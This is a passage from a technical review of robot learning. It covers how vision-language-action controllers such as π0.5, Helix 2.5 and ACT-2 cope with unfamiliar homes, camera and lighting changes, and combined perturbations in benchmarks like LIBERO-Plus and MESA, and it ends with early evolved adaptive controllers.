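Black and colleagues ran a similar test on π0.5 with housework recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Repeating the full training six times would have taken too much computation, so they first trained on the other robot data and then varied only the housework recordings. They chose the amount of training so that every version learned from the same number of distinct examples, which meant that adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount.

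The researchers tested the versions in mock homes that were absent from the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The researchers also trained a version on recordings from the test homes themselves, and it did about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations. Comparing the two separates the difficulty of the tasks from the effect of an unfamiliar home, and shows that most of that effect had disappeared for these four tasks.

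Without the other data, the robot performed significantly worse, even when the researchers trained the model directly on recordings from the test homes. Performance also fell significantly when they left out either the data from fixed arms in other homes or the data from laboratory robots. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the four household tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse at picking up a named object from a category that the robot data didn't include.

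### π0.5 in real homes

Black and colleagues also tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes. The homes and objects were new, but the types of task and robot had appeared in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, which took about two to five minutes each. The researchers ran ten trials per task in each home and scored each trial by the rough percentage of steps completed, so placing half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. By this measure, the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes.

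A version of π0.5 did much worse in the *MolmoB0T* tests. The results don't conflict, because the tasks and robots were different. But good performance in three homes doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere.

In 2025, the Toyota Research Institute tested whether pre-training on many tasks helps. It compared pre-trained controllers with controllers trained on a single task in randomised trials. The people running the robots did not know which controller was active, so they could not unconsciously give one an easier starting arrangement. After fine-tuning, the pre-trained controllers succeeded more often and coped better with changed conditions. They also needed much less data to learn a new task. The trials took place at laboratory stations, so they don't measure performance in homes.

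### π0.7 and new combinations

Physical Intelligence later developed a successor, π0.7. Ai, Amin and colleagues acknowledge in *π0.7* that earlier vision-language-action models had little ability to recombine skills. Without fine-tuning for a particular task, these models often struggled even with instructions from their training data.

Part of the difficulty was that large datasets contain many ways of doing the same task, some of them bad. A network trained on all of them without further information tends to average good and bad strategies. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with details of how the robot had performed the task, such as its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether it had made a mistake. These labels let the network learn from failures without averaging them with successes. When the robot is in use, engineers can ask for a fast attempt of quality 5.

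The description could also include a picture of the scene a short time later. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows how to hold it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. When the robot is running, a separate image-generating network produces these pictures. Training randomly left out parts of the description so that the robot could also work without them.

In one demonstration, a robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. The appliance and the task were new to it, but a person coached it with spoken-style instructions for each step, so it had to produce the movements but not the plan. Ai and colleagues can then train a component on the coaching to choose the next step, after which the robot can do the task without help. Because this version has been trained on the task, its performance is no longer a zero-shot test of planning.

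In another test, π0.7 controlled a robot for which the training data contained no laundry folding. The robot folded a T-shirt as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with the same robot. Because the operators used the same arms and grippers, the comparison shows how much of the difficulty comes from the hardware. The training data included folding by other robots and other tasks by this robot, so only the combination was new. Kirk and colleagues would call this combinatorial interpolation rather than extrapolation.

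### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

In September 2026, Figure tested its humanoid in a larger set of unfamiliar homes. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video from them. The tasks for the robot's controller, Helix 2.5, were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure started from random parameters rather than a vision-language model, and pre-trained the network on Index, its own collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. Figure then fine-tuned the network for each of the three tasks with data from places other than the test homes. The tests kept the same tasks and robot but used new homes, toys, towels and bedding. Figure had set the test objects aside beforehand,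 and a computer model and human reviewers checked that none appeared in the fine-tuning data.

The company fixed the rules in advance and used one unchanged controller per task in all 30 homes. To tidy the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most one minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel with its four corners within an inch of each other. To make the bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth. A partly finished task counted as a failure, as did any trial where a person intervened for safety.

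The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be

$$0.564 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{420}}$$

or about 52% to 61%. But trials in the same home aren't independent. If a bed stands in a narrow gap between two walls, the robot may fail to make it every time, and the fifth failure adds little to what the first four have shown about homes in general. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent trials would contain the same information:

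$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of trials and *m* is the number per home, which is 14 if Figure divided the trials equally. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the home makes no difference, and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. The table uses illustrative values of *ρ*.

| Correlation within a home | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
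| 0 | 420 | 52% to 61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49% to 64% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46% to 67% |
| 1 | 30 | 39% to 74% |

The last row is too pessimistic, because Figure says the robot succeeded at least once in every home. The intervals also apply only to homes like those in the test, and furnished rentals in one part of California may be tidier and more alike than the homes families live in.

This uncertainty is much too small to explain the effect of pre-training. Figure trained a second controller with the same fine-tuning data, design and settings, but without Index. In a blind evaluation, it succeeded in only 9% of trials. Kommersant's columnist Леви gives 8.3% in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

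The strict scoring makes 56% difficult to compare with the π0.5 results. If a robot picks up each of 14 toys with a success rate of 96%, independently of the others, it finishes the whole task in 0.96<sup>14</sup>, or 56%, of trials, but its average score with partial credit is 96%. The partial score may be the better guide for someone who wants a tidy room and doesn't mind one toy left on the floor, but it clearly isn't for a robot that drops one glass in every 25.

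Infobae also reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of a controller based on its predecessor, Helix 02, with half as much fine-tuning data. Figure had collected the older controller's data where it tested that controller. The newer robot also corrected more of its mistakes, for example by stepping back to change its position or walking round the bed to straighten a fold. Figure attributes this to pre-training. If so, videos of people may provide some of the recovery examples that ordinary robot demonstrations lack.

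In another experiment, Figure trained four models on increasingly large parts of Index, with an eightfold difference between the smallest and largest. The error in predicting actions on held-out data fell steadily with each doubling. The company used the smaller runs to predict the largest model's error, and was off by only 0.54% of the total change across the four models. The forecast did not cover success in homes, which may not improve as prediction error falls. Simchowitz and colleagues found that a controller can get worse in use while its error on held-out demonstrations keeps falling.

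Gulf News notes that all of these results come from Figure and have not been independently peer reviewed. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. The article also describes a completion rate of 56% as too low for everyday chores.

### ACT-2 and laundry

Sunday, another household robot company, reported a much higher success rate on a single task. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes 785 attempts by its wheeled robot, Memo, to fold a garment and stack it without help in homes the robot hadn't encountered. Memo succeeded in 778 of them, or 99.1%. The garments were also new to the model, but the task and the robot were not. Sunday did not fine-tune the model on data from the test homes or change the controller between homes.

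The company decided beforehand that the test would include nine types of garment, from shorts to blouses, in sizes from XXS to 8XL. It excluded socks, bras and underwear, which people usually pair or sort rather than fold. Garments started in a basket or a crumpled pile, and the robot worked from either side or the foot of the bed. Two annotators graded each attempt, one after the other. Blouses had the lowest success rate, at 18 of 19. The robot took a median of 2 minutes and 13 seconds per garment.

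A fold could count as a success and still have flaws. On a five-star scale, with one star removed for each kind of flaw, 73.8% of the folds were perfect and 98.3% had at least four stars. Sunday gives the number of attempts but not the number of homes, so the uncertainty for new homes could be considerably greater than its stated standard error of 0.3 percentage points suggests.

To measure the effect of pre-training, Sunday pre-trained several models on different shares of its data, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. The data came from people using recording equipment with sensors. Sunday tested the fine-tuned models in the settings used for fine-tuning and in new ones, and calculated each success rate from 50 attempts.

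| Share of pre-training data | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is among the clearest evidence that a controller trained on narrow data can fail in new surroundings. Sunday's controller succeeded in 96% of attempts in familiar settings, so it could fold clothes, whereas Figure's controller without Index might have been poor everywhere. The other rows are equally clear evidence that broad data can remove most of the drop in success. The perfect score is somewhat uncertain, since a robot with a true success rate of 94% has about a 5% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row.

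The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. In a separate comparison, a model pre-trained on an eighth of the data, selected for quality, succeeded in 75.6% of attempts, while one pre-trained on a random half succeeded in 64.1%. These figures are well below the 90% and 96% in the table, possibly because the tests were different, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Recombined skills or similar data

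A robot may succeed in a new home because it recombines skills it has learned or because the home resembles one it trained in. The π0.5 test on the number of training locations fits both explanations, because more locations increase the chance of a close match and also make it easier to learn what all drawers have in common.

The experiment without web data is more informative. Removing that data made π0.5 worse at picking up objects from categories that no robot had handled in training. Web pictures contain no robot movements, so the model must have combined what it learned about the objects' appearance with movements learned on other objects. Folding a T-shirt with a robot that had no laundry data also requires combining a task and a body that were not paired in training. The air fryer is a weaker case, because the coach had already broken the task into steps such as opening a drawer, which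 may have closely resembled steps in the training data.

Sunday claims that ACT-2 can learn a new behaviour from one example. The company fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on a single demonstration of a different way to fold clothes, and each copy then used its new technique on a garment that was not in its fine-tuning data. This would be hard to explain if the model had only stored whole tasks. However, the pre-training data may have included similar folds, in which case the model only had to learn which one to use.

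Figure reports that none of its three test tasks makes up more than 1.9% of Index. Infobae concludes that the results therefore don't depend on too many examples of these tasks, but 1.9% of Index could still be a lot of data. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that it receives 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Before filtering, 1.9% of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours, twice the length of the housework recordings from wheeled robots used for π0.5.

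A stronger test would follow Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments with CLIP. Robot researchers could remove every recording of bed-making from the pre-training data, keep the fine-tuning the same, and measure how much worse the robot makes beds in new homes. A small drop in performance would support the idea that the robot recombines what it learned from other tasks. They could then also remove related tasks, such as spreading tablecloths, to find out how similar to bed-making the remaining data must be.

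By recombining familiar movements and objects, a robot can work in a very large number of kitchens, but it won't learn a movement that is missing from the data. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that researchers rarely demonstrate transfer to new settings, although most uses of robots require it.

### The shortage of robot data

Robots have no record of physical work comparable to the web data used to train language models. In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this a 100,000-year data gap, based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. He argues for first using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they can collect data while they work.

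Figure agrees that the data robots need isn't on the internet, but is trying to collect it by paying people to film themselves cooking, cleaning and working in shops and factories. They upload 30 minutes of video per second, or 4.9 years of video a day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years. Figure plans to collect data a hundred times faster, which would reduce this to less than seven months.

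An hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, though, because much of the video is repetitive. Figure discards segments too similar to those it already has, and counts 373 tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 environments per 1,000 hours of data collected. If the scaling results from robot arms also apply here, growth in environments matters more than growth in hours.

Rodney Brooks, who had warned about simulated robots in 1992, argued in 2025 that training on videos of people's hands would not make a humanoid dexterous, however many hours it used, because videos leave out the most important information. People handle objects largely by touch, and a video doesn't record how hard the fingers press or when an object starts to slip.

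The evidence so far answers part of this objection. Figure reports in *Project Go-Big* that a humanoid learned to navigate from human video alone, but navigation doesn't require touch. Helix 2.5 folded towels after pre-training on human video, but it had also been fine-tuned for that task, and a towel can be held with a wide range of grip forces. Sunday's data include sensor measurements as well as video. Sunday says its earlier model, ACT-1, could hold two wine glasses in one hand without breaking them because it was sensitive to force. This suggests that robots can learn delicate handling from human recordings, but it also supports Brooks's view that touch matters.

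The shortage is also less severe if most of a robot's data can come from other bodies. π0.5 needed only about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots because data from other robots contributed so much. Data from other bodies has to transfer to a different body, camera position and gripper, which is easier between two similar arms than between a human hand and a two-fingered gripper. To test Brooks's objection, researchers could pre-train controllers with and without touch measurements, then compare them on tasks where force is critical, such as inserting a connector or peeling a soft fruit, using objects absent from all the training data.

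## Tests that change one feature of the scene at a time, from 2023

When Helix 2.5 failed to make a bed in a rented home, nobody could tell from the success rate alone whether the bed, the lighting or the surrounding space caused the failure. To find the cause of such failures, researchers start with a task that a robot handles well, change one feature of the scene and rerun the task with the same controller. Simulators suit this method because they can restore a scene exactly and then change one feature, such as the camera's position.

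In 2023, Annie Xie and colleagues changed one feature of the scene at a time to rank features by how much changing them hurt the performance of controllers trained by imitation. They built 19 simulated tasks with 11 adjustable features, and also tested a real robot. In both settings, the controllers coped fairly well with new backgrounds and badly with new camera positions. Most pairs of changes did no more harm together than the worse of the two did alone. Later tests of vision-language-action models also found that new camera positions hurt performance, but did not find the same result for pairs of changes.

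### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The best models now succeed in more than 98% of attempts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models that developers had already trained for LIBERO, several of them variants of one design, and changed the scenes in seven ways:

- They moved the main camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees.
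- They started the robot arm with its joints at different angles.
- They added objects to the table or moved the target object.
- They changed the colour, strength and direction of the light, or removed the shadows.
- They gave the walls, floor and table new textures.
- They blurred or distorted the camera images, or added fog.
- They had a language model reword the instruction. In one case, "push the plate" became "propel the flat surface used for holding food".

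The table gives success rates for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and for two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA. OpenVLA is an open model pre-trained on more than 970,000 robot recordings. The means cover all ten models.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | Mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| Camera | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 28.5% |
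| Starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 30.5% |
| Image quality | 79.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 61.0% |
| Wording | 61.0% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 65.3% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 67.5% |

A second camera on the robot's wrist explains some of the differences. Fei and colleagues moved only the main camera, so the wrist camera still gave a familiar close-up of the gripper and the object. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of these tests with the wrist camera and in 16.8% without it. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models that had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. But a second view doesn't guarantee success. π0 also takes images from several cameras, and its success rate fell to 15.8%.

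The wrist camera also seems to protect models from changes in lighting, which mostly affect the wider view. The original OpenVLA, which uses only the main camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under new lighting. An average over all ten models therefore does not show the large difference between types of robot.

A new starting pose causes a problem similar to drift in imitation learning, except that the arm is off the demonstrated path before it has made any mistake.

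### Ignored instructions and memorised positions

Rewording the instruction did less harm on average than most other changes. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were ignoring the instructions rather than understanding the new wording. To check, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the tasks that test knowledge of different objects, and dropped significantly only on long tasks with several steps.

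They then changed the target. In a scene where the robot had learned to put alphabet soup in the basket, they told it to put in another item from the same table, such as butter or tomato sauce. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in nearly every recording they examined, the robot carried out the original task. The arrangement of the table had been enough to identify the task in training, so the models could succeed there without using the instruction. Image recognition models rely on similar shortcuts, but here the misleading cue determines what the robot does.

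Fei and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that almost all the models ignore instructions completely. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of tests on the object tasks but only 53.2% on the tasks that differ mainly in their goals. If the model always ignored language, rewording would not have affected its success on either set. It seems to use the instruction when the scene leaves the goal open, and then to fail more often when the phrasing is unfamiliar.

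The layout tests suggest another shortcut. Five of the models, including π0, did only slightly worse when the researchers added unfamiliar objects to the table, so they could pick out the right object among distractions. Their success fell much further when the target was in a new place, which Fei and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised where to reach. But a model that failed might still have recognised the target and lacked training recordings of how to move the arm there.

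Training data can remove much of the opportunity for both shortcuts. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, generated a new arrangement for every demonstration and put several plausible targets in each scene. The robot then had to use the instruction to know which object to move. To separate misunderstanding from clumsiness, they calculated the language-following rate:

$$L = \frac{S}{S+D}$$

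*S* is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the requested task, and *D* is the share in which it completed a different task that was possible in the same scene.

On familiar kinds of task with one arm, π0.5 had a success rate of 62.8% and a language-following rate of 87.6%. It therefore completed the wrong task in about 9% of attempts and no task in about 28%. With categories of object absent from the fine-tuning data, its success rate fell to 26.4% and its language-following rate to 44.1%. These figures imply that it completed the wrong task in about 33% of attempts, more often than the right one.

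Wilcox and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised object positions. For ten tasks, the target objects were on one half of the table in training and on the other half in the test. π0.5's success rate fell comparatively little from its level on the familiar side, to 68.6%. The rates for π0 and GR00T N1.6, an open robot model from NVIDIA, fell more. In the two-armed version, the robots could often pick up an object with the other arm or reverse the direction of a handover. They had much more trouble using the other arm on objects with moving parts, where the contact has to be precise.

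### When two things change at once

Because a new place usually differs in several ways at once, Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair. They left out changes in wording because the model's apparent robustness to them was misleading.

To measure whether two changes make each other worse, they compare four success rates. Let *s*₀₀ be the rate with no change, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with one change each, and *s*₁₁ the rate with both. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives the shares *p*₀₀, *p*₁₀, *p*₀₁ and *p*₁₁. The measure, which they call the compositionality gap, is

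$$\Delta = p_{11} - (p_{10}+p_{11})(p_{01}+p_{11})$$

Because the four shares add up to 1, this simplifies to

$$\Delta = p_{11}\,p_{00} - p_{10}\,p_{01}$$

The gap is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other change is present. It is negative if the two changes together remove more successes than they would in that case.

With a new background, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of trials, and with a moved camera in 57.3%. Its success rate without changes was 97.1%. The background therefore left 88% of the successes and the camera 59%. If the effects simply multiplied, both changes together would leave about 52% of the successes, for a success rate of 50.6%. The measured rate was 37.7%. The four rates add up to 277.85%, so the shares are about 0.349 for no change, 0.309 for the background, 0.206 for the camera and 0.136 for both. The gap is then

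$$\Delta \approx 0.136 \times 0.349 - 0.309 \times 0.206 \approx -0.016$$

The number corresponds to a loss of 13 percentage points beyond what we would predict from the separate effects. It looks small because it is a difference between products of shares.

The gap was negative for all 15 pairs, and for 12 of them it was unlikely to be due to chance. The extra loss, calculated in the same way, ranged from about 3 to 13 points. Fei and colleagues attribute this loss to features that are entangled inside the network. A simpler possibility is that a robot has some room for error, so it may still succeed with a slightly misjudged position or a slightly blurred edge, but not with both.

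These results conflict with the 2023 ranking, in which most pairs of changes did no more harm than the more harmful change alone. Here, the success rate was 57.3% when only the camera was moved, and adding a seemingly harmless new background lowered it by another 20 percentage points. The models, tasks and sizes of the changes all differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

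Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested 12 released models with up to eight changes combined. They measured how much of its normal performance each model kept, with 100 meaning no loss. The models kept an average of 16.5 with a new starting pose and random errors in the robot's movements, 8.5 with a combination of four changes, and 2.9 with a combination of eight.

However, the researchers had searched for combinations that greatly reduced the performance of two of the models, choosing from the most harmful settings of each feature. The scores therefore reflect unusually bad conditions, and an ordinary move to another kitchen might be much easier.

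### Retraining on varied scenes

To find out whether the losses in LIBERO-Plus were permanent, Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in changed scenes. They made this data by replaying the actions from LIBERO's original demonstrations and keeping the runs that still succeeded. The changes in the training data differed from those in the test. The camera angles, for example, were five degrees apart.

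This method could produce new lighting, textures, camera views and wording, because none of these affects the movement the robot has to make. The researchers left out new positions for the target object because automatically generated movements were unreliable. The data contained no new starting poses either.

| What changed in the test | Before retraining | After retraining | Included in the new training data |
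|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | yes |
| Image quality | 78.6% | 89.3% | yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | added objects only |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | yes |
| Starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | no |
| All tests | 67.9% | 79.5% | |

Retraining almost removed the camera problem, which had looked like one of the two most serious weaknesses, but the other, the starting pose, remained. As with domain randomisation, the robot improved most where the new data covered the change. The camera angle differed by only five degrees between training and test, so the result doesn't show that the model can cope with any camera position.

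Xiao and colleagues compared training data that changes one feature at a time with data made for a particular combination of four changes. Fine-tuning π0.5 on scenes with different settings of those four changes raised its score on held-out scenes with the same combination by 31.8 points. Fine-tuning it on LIBERO-Plus data, which contained more successful runs but only one kind of change at a time, raised the score by 10.9 points. Practising each change separately therefore wasn't enough to prepare the robot for all four together. The test used only 11 held-out scenes, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

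### Small changes and chance

The size of a change matters as much as its type. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GR00T N1.5 on four longer tasks in simulated kitchens, including stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. They varied the lighting, the camera angle, the position of the robot's base and the sharpness of the images, each at three strengths. Without these changes, the average success rate was 73.8%.

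| Strongest change tested | Success lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Light reduced to 40% | 2.5 |
| Main camera turned by up to 10 degrees | 13.8 |
| Robot base displaced, typically by about 10 cm in each direction and turned by about 10 degrees | 26.3 |
| Heavy blur | 73.8 |

Moving the camera hurt performance much less than in LIBERO-Plus, which changed the viewpoint far more and also varied the camera's distance. The wrist camera again stayed the same. Blur was the most harmful change here, whereas π0 and OpenVLA-OFT had performed fairly well with poor images in LIBERO-Plus. A general ranking of features is therefore hard to justify without stating how much each one changed. Even then, changes in camera angle and in the floor are hard to compare because one is measured in degrees and the other in centimetres.

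RoboCasa-Shift also recorded how far the robot got before it failed. With heavy blur, all 59 runs that would have succeeded with clear images failed before completing the first stage of the task. Light blur and turning the camera by up to six degrees each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points, but early failures were more common with blur. Under light blur, 36% of the new failures came before the end of the first stage, compared with 19% when the camera was turned.

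To reduce the effect of luck, Wang and colleagues ran every scene in pairs with the same objects, starting state and random numbers, changing only the feature under test. When they reduced the light to 40%, ten of the 80 pairs went from success to failure and eight went from failure to success. There were only two fewer successes overall, although the outcome changed in 18 pairs. A robot can therefore be sensitive to light even when its average performance hardly changes.

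Test results can also differ when nobody changes anything on purpose. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a model based on π0.5 that won a 2025 competition on BEHAVIOR-1K, a large set of simulated household activities. When they reran it with the released parameters and the official software, its scores differed from the published ones on most of the 50 tasks, and by more than 27% on three of them. They suspect the cause is small differences in how the simulator draws light and shadows, though they didn't isolate it. Their results show that comparing two single runs can be misleading.

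Most of the errors found in the same study would not show up in a test that only moved a camera or dimmed a light. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings and noted the errors in each task. The most common was failing to grasp an object. A book lying flat on a table, for instance, has no edge for the gripper to hold until the robot pushes it to the side. The robots also collided with furniture and sometimes mixed up tasks, in one case by putting a shoe in the fridge.

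### Narrow fine-tuning or limited pre-training

The most important objection to LIBERO-Plus is that its tests may measure the effects of narrow fine-tuning instead of the limits of pre-training. In the last stage of training, developers had fine-tuned the models on a small set of simulated scenes in which the camera and the robot's starting pose hardly varied. A model might have learned to handle many camera positions in pre-training, then lost this ability because every new example used nearly the same one.

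The retraining experiment supports part of this objection. After training on varied views, a model with the same design and pre-training reached 92.8% with moved cameras, so neither made failure inevitable. But OpenVLA's pre-training data came from many robots and laboratories, and this variety did not protect it from the effects of fine-tuning. Someone who buys a robot fine-tuned for one kitchen still faces the loss, whichever stage of training caused it.

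An experiment can separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning by changing the pre-training and keeping the fine-tuning data the same. *VLA-GAUGE* comes close to this, because all 12 of its models had LIBERO in their training data. Without training the models further, Xiao and colleagues tested them on new tasks, some within the range of LIBERO's data and some outside it. The average success rate was 32.9% within the range and 7.2% outside it. π0.5 reached 64.1% within the range and 45.5% outside it, where no other model exceeded 14.8%.

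Training on LIBERO therefore doesn't reduce every model to the same level. Broad pre-training is one plausible reason for π0.5's lead, but the models also differ in design, so the comparison can't confirm this. SimpleVLA-RL had a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but only 12.3% on new tasks labelled as similar. Either the model had learned very little beyond the original scenes, or the new tasks were less similar to them than labelled.

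*MESA* provides a cleaner comparison. Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on the same 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 one-arm tasks, and on a similar set for two arms. One model had the same design as π0 and the same pre-training on pictures and text, but no pre-training on robot data.

| Test with one arm | π0 design without robot pre-training | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of task | 30.7% | 43.1% | 62.8% |
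| New examples of familiar objects | 22.7% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 17.7% | 27.5% | 46.7% |
| New categories of object | 7.7% | 11.6% | 26.4% |

Robot pre-training improved π0's results on every test with one arm, but it helped about as much with familiar tasks as with unfamiliar ones. On new categories of object, π0 kept 27% of the success rate it had on familiar kinds of task, compared with 25% for the version without robot pre-training and 42% for π0.5. With two arms, π0 averaged 29.6% over all the tests and the version without robot pre-training averaged 30.4%, although the pre-training data included similar two-armed robots. Robot data therefore does not always help, and its effect depends on more than whether the robots look alike.

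The quality of pre-training mattered more than the amount of fine-tuning. With only ten demonstrations per task, π0.5 consistently did better than π0 with 100. Adding ten demonstrations of each of 736 further tasks brought little benefit. π0 improved from 42.2% to 54.4% when objects were on the unfamiliar side of the table, but not significantly on any other test, and π0.5 did not improve significantly on any. Varied cameras brought a large gain in LIBERO-Plus, and the difference may lie in the type of data added. The extra tasks mostly added more objects for the same actions, whereas the LIBERO-Plus data added the same kind of change that appeared in the test.

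Fine-tuning may also damage what a model has learned from the web. In GR00T N1.6, the part of the network that processes pictures and text stayed unchanged during training. In tests with two arms and new categories of object, GR00T N1.6 succeeded 26.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for π0.5, even though π0.5 was better overall. This would fit with fine-tuning having weakened π0.5's knowledge of unfamiliar objects, but other differences between the two models could also explain it.

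A test of GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model with no fine-tuning on these tasks, supports the same conclusion. The model controlled the two-armed robot by calling software tools that moved the grippers, and it succeeded in 41.2% of familiar tasks and 52.4% of tasks with new object categories. New objects therefore don't necessarily make a task harder. But the model did badly at handovers and at opening and closing things, so a different mix of tasks could explain its higher score on the new objects.

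The most direct way to separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning would be to test a model before and after fine-tuning, but this is difficult in simulation. Wilcox and colleagues ran models trained on real robot data in their simulator without fine-tuning, and the simulator differed so much from that data that success rates were too low to rank the models reliably. Sunday avoided this problem by comparing models with different amounts of pre-training on a physical robot, using the same fine-tuning throughout. The large gain in new settings is strong evidence that the benefits of pre-training can survive fine-tuning, at least for folding clothes.

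### Tests on physical robots

Simulated tests are useful only if real robots fail in similar ways. Wilcox and colleagues compared their results with RoboArena, where people judge pairs of models on real robots without knowing which is which. Among the five designs that appear in both, π0.5 came first and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, came second each time. The results differed mainly on whether π0's robot pre-training made it better. The comparison supports the general ranking of the models, but it doesn't test whether moving a camera reduces a real robot's performance as much as a simulated one's.

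For cameras, Gao and colleagues have some direct evidence from a real arm, where more varied training data did not help significantly. Physical tests rarely have enough trials to measure each feature separately, because researchers have to put every object back by hand. With ten attempts per condition, a drop from seven successes to four could easily be due to chance.

Real robots also face changes that a simulator may leave out. In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 120 demonstrations per task to control full-sized humanoids. In one task, the robot picked up a box from a bed and carried it to a distant table. When the researchers tripled the number of steps in which the network removes noise from its commands, the robot's average score fell from 70% to 30%, although the room and the task were the same. They suggest that the longer computing time, up from 0.075 to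 0.115 seconds, may have been partly responsible. Their own controller took 0.123 seconds and scored 86.7%, so delay can't be the whole explanation. Each version was run only ten times, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

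## Robots that change their behaviour after deployment, from 2000

Varied training prepares a robot best for the kinds of change its designers thought to include. A robot can also alter its behaviour after deployment, based on what it experiences in its new surroundings. The designers then don't have to predict each change, but the robot needs some way to find behaviour that works.

### Evolved rules for changing connections

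Urzelai and Floreano (2001), in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, evolved rules for changing a network's connections instead of the connection strengths themselves. Every robot began its trial with small random connection strengths, so at first it moved at random. Ten times a second, each strength *w* then changed by *η*Δ*w*. The genome set the rate *η* and chose one of four formulas for Δ*w*, the simplest of which was

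$$\Delta w = (1-w)\,x\,y$$

Here *x* is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal and *y* the activity of the one that receives it. The connection strengthens when both are active together, and the factor 1 − *w* keeps its strength, *w*, from exceeding 1. With *w* = 0.2, *x* = 0.5, *y* = 0.8 and *η* = 0.3, the strength rises by about 0.1. Researchers call this Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed a similar rule for the brain in 1949. The other three formulas can also weaken a connection. None of the four formulas uses a score, so the robot can keep adjusting in places where nobody measures its performance.

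The robot, a Khepera, had to cross a black area at one end of an arena to switch on a lamp at the other end, then wait under the lamp. Fitness was the share of a 50-second trial that the robot spent under the lit lamp. After 200 generations in simulation, the best controllers with changing connections scored about 0.6 and the best with fixed connections about 0.5. A person driving the robot scored about 0.75.

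Urzelai and Floreano then stopped evolution and changed the conditions:

- They made the walls grey or black, so that the infrared sensors detected them only at close range. The adaptive controllers still completed the task, while none of the fixed ones could.
- They moved the controllers from simulation to a physical Khepera, and the adaptive ones lost less of their performance.
- They transferred the controllers to the much larger Koala robot. The adaptive ones did only slightly worse than on the Khepera, and the fixed ones lost significantly more.
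- They put the switch and the lamp in random places. Fitness fell by about 25% for the adaptive controllers and 65% for the fixed ones.

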